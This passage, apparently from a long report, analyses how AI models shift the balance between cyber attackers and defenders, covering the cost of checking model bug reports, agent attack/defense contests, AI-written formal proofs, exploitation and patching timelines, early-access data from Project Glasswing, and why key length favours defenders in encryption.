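Some flaws are hard to recognize even when they occur. A tool can easily detect a crash, but Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which rarely cause one. In a logic bug, software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. The missing check in the clinics' program is an example, since the program runs normally while it shows a patient someone else's results. The thief can see at a glance that he has a stranger's records, but an automated tool can't detect the problem unless somebody has given it the rule.

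Checking the model's output isn't always easy for attackers either. An attacker needs a copy of the target's software to test an exploit unnoticed. Some attacks on encryption would take too much computing power to run in full.

An owner has to check what an AI agent does as well as what it finds. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that nobody can fully predict or explain such an agent's actions, which makes the agent harder to review for safety before use. Even an ordinary network scanner can do catastrophic damage in a power plant, where the equipment is delicate. An owner may therefore want a person to approve each step. That protects against accidents but doesn't restrain an attacker, who can approve everything. Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain in the short term, though they think the technology may eventually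 make good defense more widely available.

### The price of a true find

If each check takes c in money or time, and a share h of the model's reports is correct, then each true find takes c/h in checking. If 5% of reports are correct, an attacker who can check each one automatically for 1 cent pays 20 cents per true find. A maintainer may need 30 minutes to check each report by hand, or 10 hours per true find.

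| Share of reports that are correct | Automatic check, 1 cent each | Expert check, 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 cents | 10 hours |
| 50% | 2 cents | 1 hour |
| 90% | 1.1 cents | 33 minutes |

The expert's cost is the same multiple of the attacker's in every row, but accuracy affects whether the expert can afford to check the reports. At $100 an hour, confirming a real flaw costs the expert $1,000 when 5% of reports are correct and about $56 when 90% are. A volunteer project might reasonably ignore the model in the first case and use it in the second, while the attacker can use it in both. An unreliable model is therefore worth more to the side that can check its output cheaply, and improving its accuracy saves the other side more money.

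Defenders can sometimes use the same easy check as attackers. A company can require a working exploit with every report and run it automatically on a test machine. That filters out false reports, but it also discards real flaws that nobody has managed to exploit yet, and it doesn't show how to repair the ones that remain.

When Anthropic began reporting flaws that Claude had found in open-source software, it tuned the process to reduce false positives and avoid wasting maintainers' time. A strict filter like that usually discards some real flaws too. An attacker with the same model can keep the doubtful reports and test them for a cent each.

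The 5% and the 30 minutes are close to figures from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year were real flaws. He classed about 20% of all the reports as "AI slop", meaning worthless reports generated with language models. Three or four members of the security team looked at each report, often for half an hour and sometimes for much longer. If three people spend 30 minutes each on every report, the team does 30 hours of work for each real flaw. Senders could produce a plausible report in minutes and might earn a reward if it was right. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove that incentive.

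The reports then improved. By April 2026 Stenberg was complaining less about slop than about the number of reports, many of them good. The same happened on the Linux kernel's security list, where most reports were correct by then. Anthropic had outside security firms check most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, and 62.4% were in fact high or critical. At 30 minutes per report, checking takes 33 minutes for each real flaw and 48 minutes for each severe one. The 90.6% slightly overstates how many reports were useful, because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

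Models have become more accurate, but they now produce so many reports that there still aren't enough people to check them. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reported in May that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects. One full-time expert spending 30 minutes on each would need nearly six years to check them all. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report many of the flaws it has confirmed.

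### One model in both roles

In some experiments, researchers have tested the same AI agents at both attack and defence. BountyBench, which Andy Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025, used 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. OpenAI's Codex CLI found a flaw unaided in 5% of cases. When the researchers described a flaw to it, it wrote a working exploit 32.5% of the time and a successful patch 90% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the figures were 5%, 57.5% and 87.5%. The researchers' own simpler agents were about as good at exploiting as at patching.

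The agents BountyBench tested are long out of date, but its method of grading patches still matters. A patch passed if it stopped a known exploit and the program still passed its tests. The researchers had therefore already solved much of the defender's problem of checking patches, but a patch could still pass while leaving a similar flaw open nearby in the code.

*Cybersecurity AI*, published by Francesco Balassone and colleagues in October 2025, describes attack/defense contests that were a harder test because nobody told the agents where the flaws were. The researchers ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a site where people practice hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams had identical Linux machines. Each team ran two agents on Claude Sonnet 4, one to protect its own machine and one to break into the other team's.

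| What counts as success | Teams, out of 46 | Rate | Compared with getting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | Higher (p = 0.0193) |
| Defender patches a flaw and services keep running throughout | 11 | 23.9% | No significant difference (p = 0.81) |
| All of that, and no intruder gets in | 7 | 15.2% | No significant difference (p = 0.21) |

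If attackers and defenders were equally successful, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.0193). Defense therefore did better on the loosest definition, but the advantage disappeared once a patch had to leave the services running to count.

Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 lost some service during the match. Defending agents often changed settings that had nothing wrong with them, such as those for remote login. In ten of the eleven matches that had a winner, the two teams had earned the same number of points for attacking, so the team whose services had stayed up more won.

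This fits the difference in how hard it is for each side to check its work. An attacking agent can confirm success as soon as the target runs its command. A defending agent can test the service after a change, but its tests may not cover everything that users or the contest's own checks require.

The strictest definition is also flawed, because a machine can stay safe without being well defended. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, including some on which the defender hadn't patched anything, so some of the seven complete successes may be due more to a weak attacker than to a good patch.

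With only 46 teams, the comparison is also imprecise. For defenses that kept services running, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 22-point advantage for attackers to a 14-point advantage for defenders. Defenders also had administrator access to their machine, while attackers started with only a network address. Real owners have that access too, but this difference means the experiment can't isolate the effect of checking.

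Fifteen minutes was probably not enough for longer attacks, since only one team took full control of its opponent's machine. People also had to step in when the agents got stuck. Two of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software they tested, and *Cybersecurity AI* ends by urging defenders to adopt it. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would be cheap, since all 23 matches cost $194 in fees, but Hack The Box shut down the contest platform in June 2025.

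### Proofs that a computer can check

Defenders would be in a much better position if they could check a claim about every input as easily as an attacker checks an exploit. Formal verification makes this possible for some claims. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must never do, and then proves that the program meets it. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq check the proof step by step, using a fairly small component called the kernel, which rejects any proof with a gap.

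A proof can cover every input without trying each one. Suppose a list has 100 items, numbered from 0 to 99, and a program checks that n is between 0 and 99 before reading item n. The program can't read past the end of the list, whatever n is. The proof relies only on the check and the length of the list, so it takes the same effort whether n has a hundred possible values or 18 quintillion.

For decades, writing such proofs cost too much for most software. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system core that took 20 person-years to verify. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it has 8,700 lines of C code and needed 200,000 lines of proof. Each person-year of work therefore verified about 435 lines of code.

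Language models suit the work of writing proofs because a wrong proof does little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates nonsense, since the checker will reject it and make the model try again. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds and each check costs 1 cent, the checks cost $1 per valid proof, plus the cost of running the model. A defender with such a checker can tolerate an unreliable model as well as an attacker who checks output with a script.

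Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude took existing tests, which feed each library large numbers of random and malformed inputs, and turned them into statements about every input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these test programs. The proofs show that each program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

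The work took a few weeks, during which Claude found and patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. Keles puts the proof code at a billion lines. That is too much for anyone to read, but people don't need to read it because Rocq's kernel checks it.

The comparison with seL4 makes the newer work look better than it should, because seL4's proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, which is much more than not crashing. But other AI-written proofs cover more than crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified key security properties of the software library behind the Signal messaging app, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read past messages. People guided one AI agent as it wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The result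 was about 6.5 million lines of proof that only a computer needs to check. These rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to read and trust, or one for every 250 lines of proof.

### What a proof leaves out

The 26,000 lines matter because the kernel checks only that the conclusion follows, not whether the specification is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs take less work, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing what to assume. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but Keles makes much the same argument. He thinks people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that somebody has proved.

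Keles also worries about the growing amount of this work. Researchers used to review well-known proofs such as seL4's closely and build on them for years, and they still found bugs in the verified systems. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. Few people are qualified to judge whether a specification is meaningful, so experts may now have to spend the time they once spent on proofs reading definitions instead.

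A small experiment shows that a program can fail even when its proofs hold. Ten AI agents had built and verified lean-zip, a program that compresses and unpacks files. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then unpacking any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had Claude attack it. In 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

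One bug was in the unverified code that reads an archive's header. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to make room for them. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run. The proofs assumed that the runtime worked correctly. But when a program requested an amount of memory close to the largest 64-bit number, the runtime added 24 bytes, the total wrapped around to a tiny number, and the program got a block of memory far too small for its data.

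The theorem about compressing and unpacking covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor made, but an attacker can write a file by hand that no compressor would produce. Other theorems may cover such files, but a reader who saw only this one could easily think it covered them.

Anthropic's proofs have similar limits. According to EconoTimes, they apply only to the chosen test programs, each running as a single thread on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. Far more computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. However, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers an entire x86 program running under Linux.

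These proofs, like the Signal ones, are about compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so they don't require trusting the compiler, the program that translates what people write into those instructions. However, a proof applies to one version of a program. If the developers change a line, somebody has to check that the proof still works and repair it if it doesn't.

A completed proof does little for an attacker, but a failed attempt can help because it sometimes stops exactly where the program is wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 write a formal description of one of the company's own programs. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. An attacker could do the same with any open-source program and keep the results secret. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications that Claude couldn't prove, which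 might give attackers hints, although a failure may only mean that the model got stuck.

Proofs also suit some software better than others. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, whose job engineers can define exactly, and a user interface to the seat, for which there is no formula. The clinics' program is somewhere in between. The rule that patients may see only their own results is short and precise, and the company could prove that its program always follows it. But someone would first have to think of writing the rule down, and a company that had done so would probably have already added the missing check.

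## Who can act on the output first

A proof about the clinics' program, or an ordinary patch to it, protects only the clinics that run the proved or patched version. An attacker can use a working exploit immediately, and a published patch helps attackers write one by showing where the flaw was.

How dangerous the patch gap is depends on how soon attackers start using a flaw and how long owners take to install the fix.

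### How soon attackers strike

Some attacks now begin within hours. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against newly published flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to write, test and run exploits. The agents ran their first commands on a real target in under four hours, and the campaign broke into at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

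OpenEMR is a free medical-records program that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. On November 8, 2026, VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, published a batch of flaws in it and then put decoy copies of the program online. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers were using five OpenEMR flaws against the decoys within 24 hours.

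These cases show only how fast an attack can come. Several organizations try to measure how fast attacks usually come, but their results differ widely because they time different intervals.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, puts the average time to exploitation in 2025 at −7 days, which means attackers routinely strike before a patch exists (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The Zero Day Clock, a public website, counts from the day a flaw enters the public list of known flaws and reports a median of zero days for flaws from 2025 (ZeroDayClock, *Methodology*). VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts from the same day but reports a median of 80 days.

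| Who measures | What they time | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch to exploitation, mean | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | Public record to exploitation, median, by the year of the flaw | 771 days (2018 flaws) | 0 days (2025 flaws) |
| VulnCheck | Public record to exploitation, median, by when VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |

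All of these figures leave out flaws that attackers never exploit. According to the Zero Day Clock, attackers exploit roughly 1.5% of flaws.

Mandiant's average can be −7 days even if most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit three flaws 3 days after their patches and a fourth 37 days before its patch, the average is −7 days. Installing patches faster would still help against three of the four.

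The Zero Day Clock's figure fell from 771 days to zero partly because of when the site counted. In May 2026, the date of the table, a flaw from 2025 had been public for 16 months at most. The 2025 median therefore couldn't have been close to 771 days, however slow attackers were, and flaws from 2025 that attackers first use in 2028 will raise it later. The 2026 row has a median of zero, but it is based on only 44 flaws.

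Jericho (2026), who works on a commercial database of flaws, raises further objections in *Zero Day Clock*. Almost nobody tracked exploitation systematically in 2018. A flaw's public record can also appear long after the flaw became public, which makes the gap look shorter than it was. Jericho's database lists 89 zero-days for 2024, while the website listed 320.

VulnCheck's median is longer because it includes old flaws that attackers have only just started exploiting. About 30% of the 495 flaws it listed in the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a year. The share of flaws that attackers were exploiting by the day they were published fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%.

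Two security companies' figures can seem to contradict each other because their definitions differ. Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). In VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year, only 39% had started within a month.

Attackers have probably become faster, but most of the speedup came before AI models could write exploits well. Mandiant doesn't consider breaches in 2025 to be the direct result of AI.

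### How long owners take to install the fix

Verizon's yearly report on data breaches has the best-known figures on patch installation. It uses a list, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, which are the ones owners have most reason to fix. CyberScoop reports that the median time to patch one fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Across more than 13,000 organizations, only 26% of these flaws were fully fixed in 2025, down from 38%.

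The 43-day figure presumably covers only the flaws that organizations finished fixing, since the rest have no finishing date. If so, it understates how long installation takes.

One reason for the delay is the number of flaws to fix. The median organization had 16 from CISA's list to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Verizon collected the data before AI-assisted searching took off, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out, so AI didn't cause the increase, and owners were already falling behind before it began to add to their work.

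If attackers start using a flaw one day after the patch comes out and a hospital installs the patch after 43 days, the hospital is exposed for 42 days. If a better model lets the software's maker release the patch a week sooner, the attacks and the installation both happen a week sooner, so the hospital is still exposed for 42 days. To shorten that period, it has to install patches faster. CISA now tells US government agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. AI could help by testing patches against an organization's own systems, but the experts surveyed in 2025 expected it to help less with deploying fixes than with any other part of defense.

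### Organizations that nobody used to attack

Some organizations take far longer than the median to install patches. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them "trailing-edge organizations". They depend on old software and have too few security staff. A UK government survey in 2025 found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

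Neglecting security may have been a reasonable risk. Attacks have needed skilled people at many stages, and there are far fewer such people than badly defended companies. A criminal with limited time picks the targets most likely to pay, so a small firm could be easy to break into and still never be attacked.

Suppose an attack on such a firm takes $5,000 worth of a criminal's time and has a 10% chance of earning $20,000. The expected return is $2,000, so the criminal doesn't bother. If an AI agent can do the work for $100, the attack becomes worth trying, even though neither the firm's defenses nor the chance of success has changed. The criminal can also try it on a thousand similar firms.

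In the contest function, a model that multiplies defense by four does little for a firm whose defense is close to zero. It does nothing for a firm that has access to the same model as its attackers but doesn't use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that much writing about the offense-defense balance overlooks this because it assumes that defenders respond when attackers invest more. Leading technology companies do respond. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in the widely used database program SQLite and had it fixed before release. Trailing-edge firms tend to spend more only after a successful attack, so many may start using AI for defense only after attackers have used it against them.

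Catching up with today's best defenders wouldn't be enough, because attackers will be able to write exploits sooner than they do now. A firm that reaches a two-week patching schedule in 2027 may by then need a two-day one.

### When doubling both sides' speed isn't neutral

Cosandal and colleagues model the race between attackers and defenders mathematically. New flaws appear in a system at a rate γ. The defender discovers each one at a rate δ and queues it for patching, and the patching team can fix flaws at a rate μ.

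Because new flaws keep arriving, the time a flaw spends in the queue depends on the team's spare capacity, μ − γ. If the team can fix 10 flaws a week and 8 arrive, a flaw spends half a week in the queue on average. If 9 arrive, it spends a week.

Meanwhile, attackers gather around each unpatched flaw. A few find it independently. Each active attacker also draws in others at a rate λ, and attacks and then leaves at a rate θ, so the crowd grows at a rate of λ − θ. The expected number of attacks on each flaw is finite only if the crowd grows more slowly than both of the defender's rates:

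λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ

If AI doubles the speed of both sides, a system can go from meeting this condition to failing it. In Cosandal and colleagues' example, AI doubles the rates at which attackers arrive and at which defenders discover and patch flaws:

| Rate | Before | Both sides doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers, λ − θ | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery by the defender, δ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
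| Spare patching capacity, μ − γ | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected attacks per flaw | 34 | Infinite |

Patching was the slowest part of the defense before the change, but afterwards discovery is, and it can't keep up with the attackers.

Defenders fix most flaws before many attackers arrive, but a few flaws stay hidden for a long time and attract so many attackers that they make the average infinite. With the doubled rates, the number of attackers on each undiscovered flaw grows by about 73% per unit of time, while about 61% of those flaws stay undiscovered. The product of 1.73 and 0.61 is slightly more than 1, so the growth in attackers outweighs the decline in undiscovered flaws.

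The result depends heavily on which rates AI changes. In the example, AI doubles λ from 0.4 to 0.8 but leaves θ at 0.25, so the difference between them more than triples. AI therefore speeds up the attackers' growth more than the defender's discovery. If AI also doubled θ, so that attackers finished and moved on twice as fast, the same formula would give about 7 attacks per flaw, compared with the original 34. If new flaws also appeared twice as fast, perhaps because AI was writing more code, the result would be exactly 34 again, because every rate would have doubled.

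So in this model of the race, equal access leaves the balance unchanged if the shared tool speeds up every part by the same factor, including the parts that belong to neither side. If some parts speed up less than others, equal access can favor either side.

The model also shows how to divide a fixed defense budget between finding flaws and patching them. If the two rates must add up to a fixed total, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. With a total of 0.7 and new flaws arriving at 0.3, that means a discovery rate of 0.2 and a patching rate of 0.5. An organization that buys an AI tool to find flaws but adds nobody to fix them moves further from that balance if patching was already the slower part.

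The rates in the example are invented, so we can't tell from the model which side of the boundary real systems are on. Real attackers are also limited in number, and in a second version of the model, where their interest in a flaw fades, the average stays finite. The model also leaves out the patch gap, because in it a finished patch protects everyone at once and doesn't alert attackers. Treating installation as part of patching would make the defender's second rate much lower.

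### What happened when some defenders got the model first

Project Glasswing provides real data on defenders who could act sooner. In April 2026, Anthropic gave 12 organizations, including itself, access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, and IBM joined in May. Mosk compares these 13 organizations with 267 Chinese technology firms over the six months before and after the launch. Anthropic's terms barred the Chinese firms from using the model throughout that period.

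The number of flaws that the Glasswing firms published in their own products rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 more per firm each month, on top of an average of 29. Adding Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, barely changes the estimate, because they published only 10 flaws in that period. The number of high-impact flaws also grew about two and a half times. The number found by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32.

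Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller, Chinese law restricts what they may publish, and they couldn't use Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had put on general sale elsewhere in February. When Mosk separates the effects of the two models, the increase in disclosures from Mythos Preview is about 63%. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 40%, but that comparison has to stop in May, before Anthropic extended access to some 150 more organizations.

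Repairs didn't slow down. Mosk checked this using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and records when a fix appears. The results rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The makers of several versions of Linux also passed on fixes for the Glasswing firms' flaws as quickly as before, typically within a day. These figures cover only flaws that the firms fixed and published, so they wouldn't show a backlog of unfixed ones.

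Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos Preview. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. So some of the benefit may have spread to companies without the model.

The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, about two thirds of its earlier level of 1.4%. The share that attackers were already exploiting at publication fell by about 70%. But the number of exploited flaws, about 6.5 a month across all the Glasswing firms, didn't change. Mosk compared this number only with that of the large non-Chinese firms, because attackers exploited so few of the Chinese firms' flaws within the first months.

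### A smaller share of a larger total

If the share of published flaws that attackers exploit falls but the number they exploit stays the same, that doesn't show whether defenders prevented any attacks. Suppose the firms publish 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit 6, or 1.5%. With a better model, the firms publish 1,000 a month and attackers still exploit 6, or 0.6%.

Attackers might never have found or used any of the 600 extra flaws, in which case the firms fixed a lot of code without stopping an attack. Or attackers might have exploited 10 flaws a month if early repairs hadn't kept the number at 6. Attackers may also have only enough people to use 6 flaws a month, so they pick the best of whatever is available. In that case, more AI agents could raise the number quickly.

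Mosk attributes the smaller share to dilution, because the firms also published many flaws that attackers weren't using. Part of the fall is an almost automatic result of more scanning. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody detects an attack, but scans usually find flaws that nobody has seen in use.

If defenders had got to flaws before attackers, the number of zero-days should have fallen. It didn't, but there were only about four a month, and attackers had probably prepared most of them before the launch. Mosk's figures are precise enough to show that attacks on these firms didn't double, but a smaller rise or fall could have gone unnoticed.

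Some evidence also suggests that attackers lacked capacity. Publicly available exploit code for the firms' flaws increased by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of flaws. A standard scoring system rated the new flaws as just as likely to be exploited as the old ones. So attackers had more to work with but didn't exploit more of it. Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive" and doesn't treat it as established.

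Whatever the cause, the defenders had a head start. They had Mythos Preview and the attackers didn't, so the study can't show what happens when both have it. The good result also came from defenders at some of the world's richest software companies, and Mosk couldn't see whether customers installed the patches.

### The count for all software

VulnCheck's figures cover every vendor, but they are just as hard to interpret. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new public records of flaws by November 13, 2026. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. According to VulnCheck, the share that attackers exploit stayed at about 1.4%.

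VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, or 1.8% of that year's records. By comparison, 1.4% of 100,222 records is about 1,400, an increase of nearly 60%. These figures don't support the conclusion that attackers are exploiting twice as many flaws, which would follow if the number of records doubled and the exploited share stayed the same.

Even that would have required a sudden rise in the number of exploited flaws. VulnCheck listed 495 in the first half of 2026, only 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of records grew 45%. The Zero Day Clock, which combines several lists, counted 674 in the first eight months. The ratio for the first half of the year was also 1.4%, so either the 1.4% figure is that ratio, or attackers began using far more flaws in the autumn.

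The ratio is also unreliable. More organizations can now create public records, so the number of records may grow faster than the number of known flaws. For that reason, the Zero Day Clock never calculates the ratio. Attackers have also had little time to use the newest flaws, since about 40% of the year's records appeared after August.

VulnCheck checked separately whether attackers prefer flaws that AI found. By mid-2026, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had credited to AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. VulnCheck concluded that giving defenders better models was, for now, more likely to help them than to help attackers. That conclusion may be right, but the data cover only flaws that somebody reported, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it.

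A count of exploited flaws also doesn't measure how many victims each flaw has. The PaperCut campaign hit at least 440 systems through a handful of flaws, and it would have added the same number of entries to VulnCheck's list if it had hit only one system. If AI lets attackers use the same few flaws on thousands of organizations that are slow to patch, losses could rise sharply while the count stays level.

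### The repair backlog

Even the defenders with a head start found flaws faster than they could deal with them. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month, and that most were still unpublished. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra published flaws a month. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months, even if nobody found any more.

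The backlog is worse for the open-source flaws that Anthropic itself reported. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The true number of fixes is probably higher. VulnCheck had already complained in its half-year report that Anthropic wasn't keeping the ledger up to date, and Lbath and colleagues' fix rates imply about 630 fixes. Even that would be fewer than one in seven of the flaws reported to maintainers.

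Large companies can fix flaws much faster. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, which is more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft bundles its fixes into monthly updates, but customers still have to install them, and a hospital that skips a month now leaves many more known flaws open than it used to.

A backlog of unfixed flaws becomes more dangerous when attackers get an equally good model, because they can rediscover many of those flaws. A project that received 50 reports from a model in June and has fixed 10 of them by December still has 40 flaws that a model has already found.

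### Repeating the comparison under equal access

Mosk's comparison would test equal access much better if it were repeated with flaws published after attackers had a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Attackers may have had one since November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was released. It matched a newer model than Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. Mosk's exploitation data cover only flaws published through August. Data on flaws published in December, allowing three months for attackers to use them, will be complete at the end of March 2027.

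The new study should look mainly at the number of exploited flaws, because the share of published flaws that are exploited can fall just because companies publish more of them. Where possible, it should also count victims. If the number of exploited flaws rises less for the Glasswing firms than for similar firms that had to wait, the head start probably did some lasting good. An equal rise would mean that the months of early access helped them little.

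Once the model is generally available, there is no longer a group without access, so the study would also need to compare products that largely update themselves, such as web browsers, with products that need an administrator to install updates. If attackers exploit more flaws only in products that need an administrator, slow installation is the likely cause, and defenders could fix that without a better model. If exploitation also rises in products that update themselves within days, attackers are probably finding flaws before the makers do.

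## Cryptography: when equal computing power favors the defender, and when a new idea does not

Attackers and defenders of software look for the same flaws, so a lot depends on who finds them first. Encryption is different because its designers assume that the attacker has every tool the defender has.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, an idea now called Kerckhoffs's principle. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic, follows this principle. Anyone, including an attacker, can read its full description.

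A shared AI model doesn't change this arrangement. It can explain AES to both a hospital and a thief, but it can't give the thief the hospital's key, because the key is a random number the model has never been exposed to. Two people who search a program with the same model may find the same flaw, but the model doesn't help either of them guess a random number. This protection depends on the key being random. If the hospital asks a chatbot to make up a password, a thief can ask the same chatbot and may get the same one.

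### Ten more bits

A key of n bits has 2^n possible values. An attacker with no better idea has to try them one by one, which cryptographers call brute-force search. For a 128-bit key, a billion computers each trying a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all.

Each bit added to a key doubles the attacker's work in searching for it, so ten extra bits multiply that work by 2^10, or 1,024. If better chips or an AI-written program made the search 1,024 times faster, a 138-bit key would take as long to find as a 128-bit key did before.

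Lengthening an AES key from 128 to 256 bits gives the honest user about 40% more work, because AES repeats its scrambling step 14 times instead of 10. The attacker has 2^128 times as many keys to try.

Equal growth in computing power therefore favors the defender. Suppose both sides' computers become twice as fast, and honest use takes time proportional to the length of the key. The defender can go from 128 to 256 bits without waiting any longer, while the attacker can search keys only one bit longer in the same time. Even if the time for honest use grew with the cube of the key length, the defender could add 33 bits, for a 161-bit key.

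In the Tullock contest, equal growth doesn't change either side's chance of winning because both sides' investments enter the formula in the same way. In encryption, the attacker's chance of finding the key is A/2^n, where A is the number of keys the attacker can try and n is the key's length in bits. Doubling both sides' computing power doubles A, but it also lets the defender double n, which squares 2^n. The defender can even be the poorer side, since a cheap phone can encrypt a message that no government could read by trying keys.

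Attackers rarely guess keys. They steal them, trick people into giving them away, or exploit mistakes in encryption software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions that Mythos Preview had already found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries. These are ordinary software flaws that programmers can patch.

### When an idea changes the exponent

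The key-length argument depends on the attacker having no method much better than trying keys. A faster computer takes a few bits off a key's strength, but a new mathematical attack can cut the strength in half, for example from 128 bits to 64. That reduces the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, which one of the billion computers in the example could do in about seven months.

| What changes | Steps to find a 128-bit key | Key length that restores the old strength |
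|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2^128 | 128 bits |
| Computers become 1,024 times faster | 2^128, in the time 2^118 took before | 138 bits |
| Computers become about a million times faster | 2^128, in the time 2^108 took before | 148 bits |
| A new attack halves the exponent | 2^64 | 256 bits |
| A new attack takes only n³ steps | About 2 million | About 7 trillion bits |

In the last row, longer keys don't help, because the attacker's work grows about as slowly as the honest user's. A large enough quantum computer would have a similar effect on the most common kinds of public-key cryptography, which let two computers check each other's signatures or agree on a secret key without any earlier contact. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these with methods that should resist quantum computers too.

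Nobody has proved that the attacks in the last two rows are impossible for the systems people use. A proof that a program implements a cipher correctly doesn't rule them out either, because it assumes the cipher is strong. Cryptographers trust a system mainly because many capable people have tried to break it and failed.

In *some notes about anthropics new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) thinks this trust is better founded for some systems than for others. Symmetric ciphers such as AES, where the sender and receiver share a key, are designed to be messy and hard to untangle. Public-key systems need a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without the secret key, and people have found only a handful of mathematical problems that fit. Green argues that too few people have studied even the old ones for us to be certain that no good attacks remain, which leaves "a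 lot of fertile ground" for AI.

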